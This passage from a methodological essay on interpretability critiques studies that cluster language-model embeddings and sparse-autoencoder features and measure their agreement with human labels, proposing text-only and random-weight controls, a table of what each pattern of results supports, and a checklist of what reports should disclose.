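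The two studies disagree about the input embeddings. Bolik and colleagues describe their low scores as consistent with the earlier work, but Shani and colleagues reported an average AMI of about 0.45 for input embeddings, roughly four times as high. The studies used mostly different models and different clustering algorithms. Shani and colleagues used k-means, whereas Bolik and colleagues used k-medoids, which requires the centre of each cluster to be one of the words. Bolik and colleagues also normalised AMI by the larger of the two entropies instead of the average, but this can't reduce a score by more than half. Running k-means on Bolik and colleagues' embeddings would show how much of the gap comes from the algorithm. Until someone does this, the low scores are weak evidence about what the embeddings contain.

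Shani and colleagues' study also includes a control that scored about as high as the network's internals. The average peak score across more than 40 language models was about 0.55, and Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of static word embeddings, reached similar scores. These results support claim (a), that the clusters sort words by human category. But they are not evidence that a large language model adds anything to the patterns of word use that much simpler methods can learn.

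Shani and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its training, and its AMI rose from near zero at the first checkpoint to about 0.45. This suggests that the agreement comes from categories learned in training, not from the architecture. However, the first checkpoint came after 1,000 training steps, so it is only a substitute for a random-weight control.

### Languages at layer 0

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando obtained a higher score on an easier attribute, language. They generated 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, so they knew the correct labels from the start. On SAE features from the model's first layer (layer 0), their search for communities in a neighbour graph gave an ARI of 0.315. Agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges similar groups, gave 0.130, and k-means gave 0.118.

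The first layer has done little processing, so its activations still depend mostly on the tokens themselves. The script alone identifies eight of the languages: Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai. The other twelve use the Latin alphabet. Without a neural network, one could sort the prompts as follows:

| Method | ARI | Information about the language (bits, out of 4.32) |
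|---|---|---|
| K-means on SAE features | 0.118 | 1.14 |
| Agglomerative clustering of SAE features | 0.130 | 1.22 |
| Script alone (nine groups) | 0.158 | 2.17 |
| Neighbour graph of SAE features | 0.315 | 2.37 |
| Script and distinctive letters (13 groups) | 0.366 | 3.12 |

The last row depends on letters such as "ł", "ř", "ğ" and "ơ" always identifying Polish, Czech, Turkish and Vietnamese. Very short prompts might lack these letters, but a count of common words would identify most of the remaining languages. So the result can't support claim (b), and a network with random weights would probably also score well.

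The comparison with the other two algorithms is better evidence for claim (d) because all three used the same features and labels. K-means would have ranked above the graph by silhouette score, at 0.112 against 0.005.

A smaller run raises doubts about how far even this result generalises. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried 18 settings of the graph method on 17 languages with 200 prompts each, and the ARI was only 0.016 to 0.031. They attribute the drop to having less data. The method also returned between 185 and 396 clusters, far too many for 17 languages. Their default settings produced 271 clusters, which would have given an ARI of only about 0.10 even if they had been equal in size and never mixed languages. The NMI was 0.167, but 271 random clusters of equal size would score about 0.17. The real clusters were probably unequal, so we would need to calculate their chance level before treating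 this NMI as evidence of agreement.

### Low agreement with a successful intervention

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also strengthened a layer-0 feature that they had interpreted as Spanish. When asked to recommend a country for a holiday, the model answered "Italy" before the change and "España" after it. They give only a few such examples and no comparison with other features strengthened by the same amount. If the effect holds up, it doesn't depend on whether the clusters had an ARI of 0.315 or 0.02, because the search for language features compares prompts whose languages are already known. A feature can therefore separate Spanish from the other languages even when the clustering does not.

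An intervention on a cluster can also succeed when the agreement score is low. Suppose the clusters of customer emails barely match the anger labels, but shifting activations between the clusters' centres makes a reply beginning with "sorry" much more likely than the comparison shifts do. The network then uses some difference between the clusters, which supports claim (c), but that difference isn't anger as the labels define it. It might be whether the customer asks for a refund.

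### What each pattern of results permits

In the table below, a control is "low" if it scores clearly below the network's clusters when the clusters score high, or near chance when the clusters score low. An intervention "works" if it has a larger effect than changes of the same size in other directions.

| Agreement | Text-only control | Random-weight control | Human audit | Intervention | Strongest conclusion |
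|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high | Low | Few shared mistakes | Not done | Claim (a): the clusters sort items by the attribute, but no better than the text does |
| High | Low | As high | Few shared mistakes | Not done | Claim (a); the text-only control probably missed some of the wording |
| High | Low | Low | Few shared mistakes | Not done | Claims (a) and (b) |
| High | Low | Low | Few shared mistakes | Works | Claims (a), (b) and (c) |
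| High | Any | Any | Many shared mistakes | Not done | None from the score; estimate validity from the human labels |
| Low | High | Any | Labels accurate | Not done | The text reveals the attribute, but these clusters mostly follow something else |
| Low | Low | Low | Labels inaccurate | Not done | None about the clusters |
| Low | Low | Low | Labels accurate | Works | Claim (c), but the labels don't describe what the network uses |

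Claim (d) is not in the table because it requires the same information about both clustering methods, including how many mistakes each shares with the labeller.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can place a result in this table only if the researchers disclose enough about how they got it. They should report:

- what they clustered, from which layer, and every input to the clustering, including any measurements of the text;
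- the algorithm, the number of clusters, any items they left out, and how many settings they tried before choosing these;
- who or what assigned the labels, even if the labels came with the dataset, along with the prompt, the list of categories and when they wrote it;
- the full table of clusters against labels, which allows readers to calculate other scores;
- the exact formula for the score, its chance level for these cluster sizes, and a confidence interval based on whole documents;
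- the scores of the text-only and random-weight controls, and whether they went through the same search over settings;
- how many items people checked, how they chose them, and how often the clusters and labels were wrong together;
- the result that would have counted against their claim, and whether they wrote it down before seeing the score.
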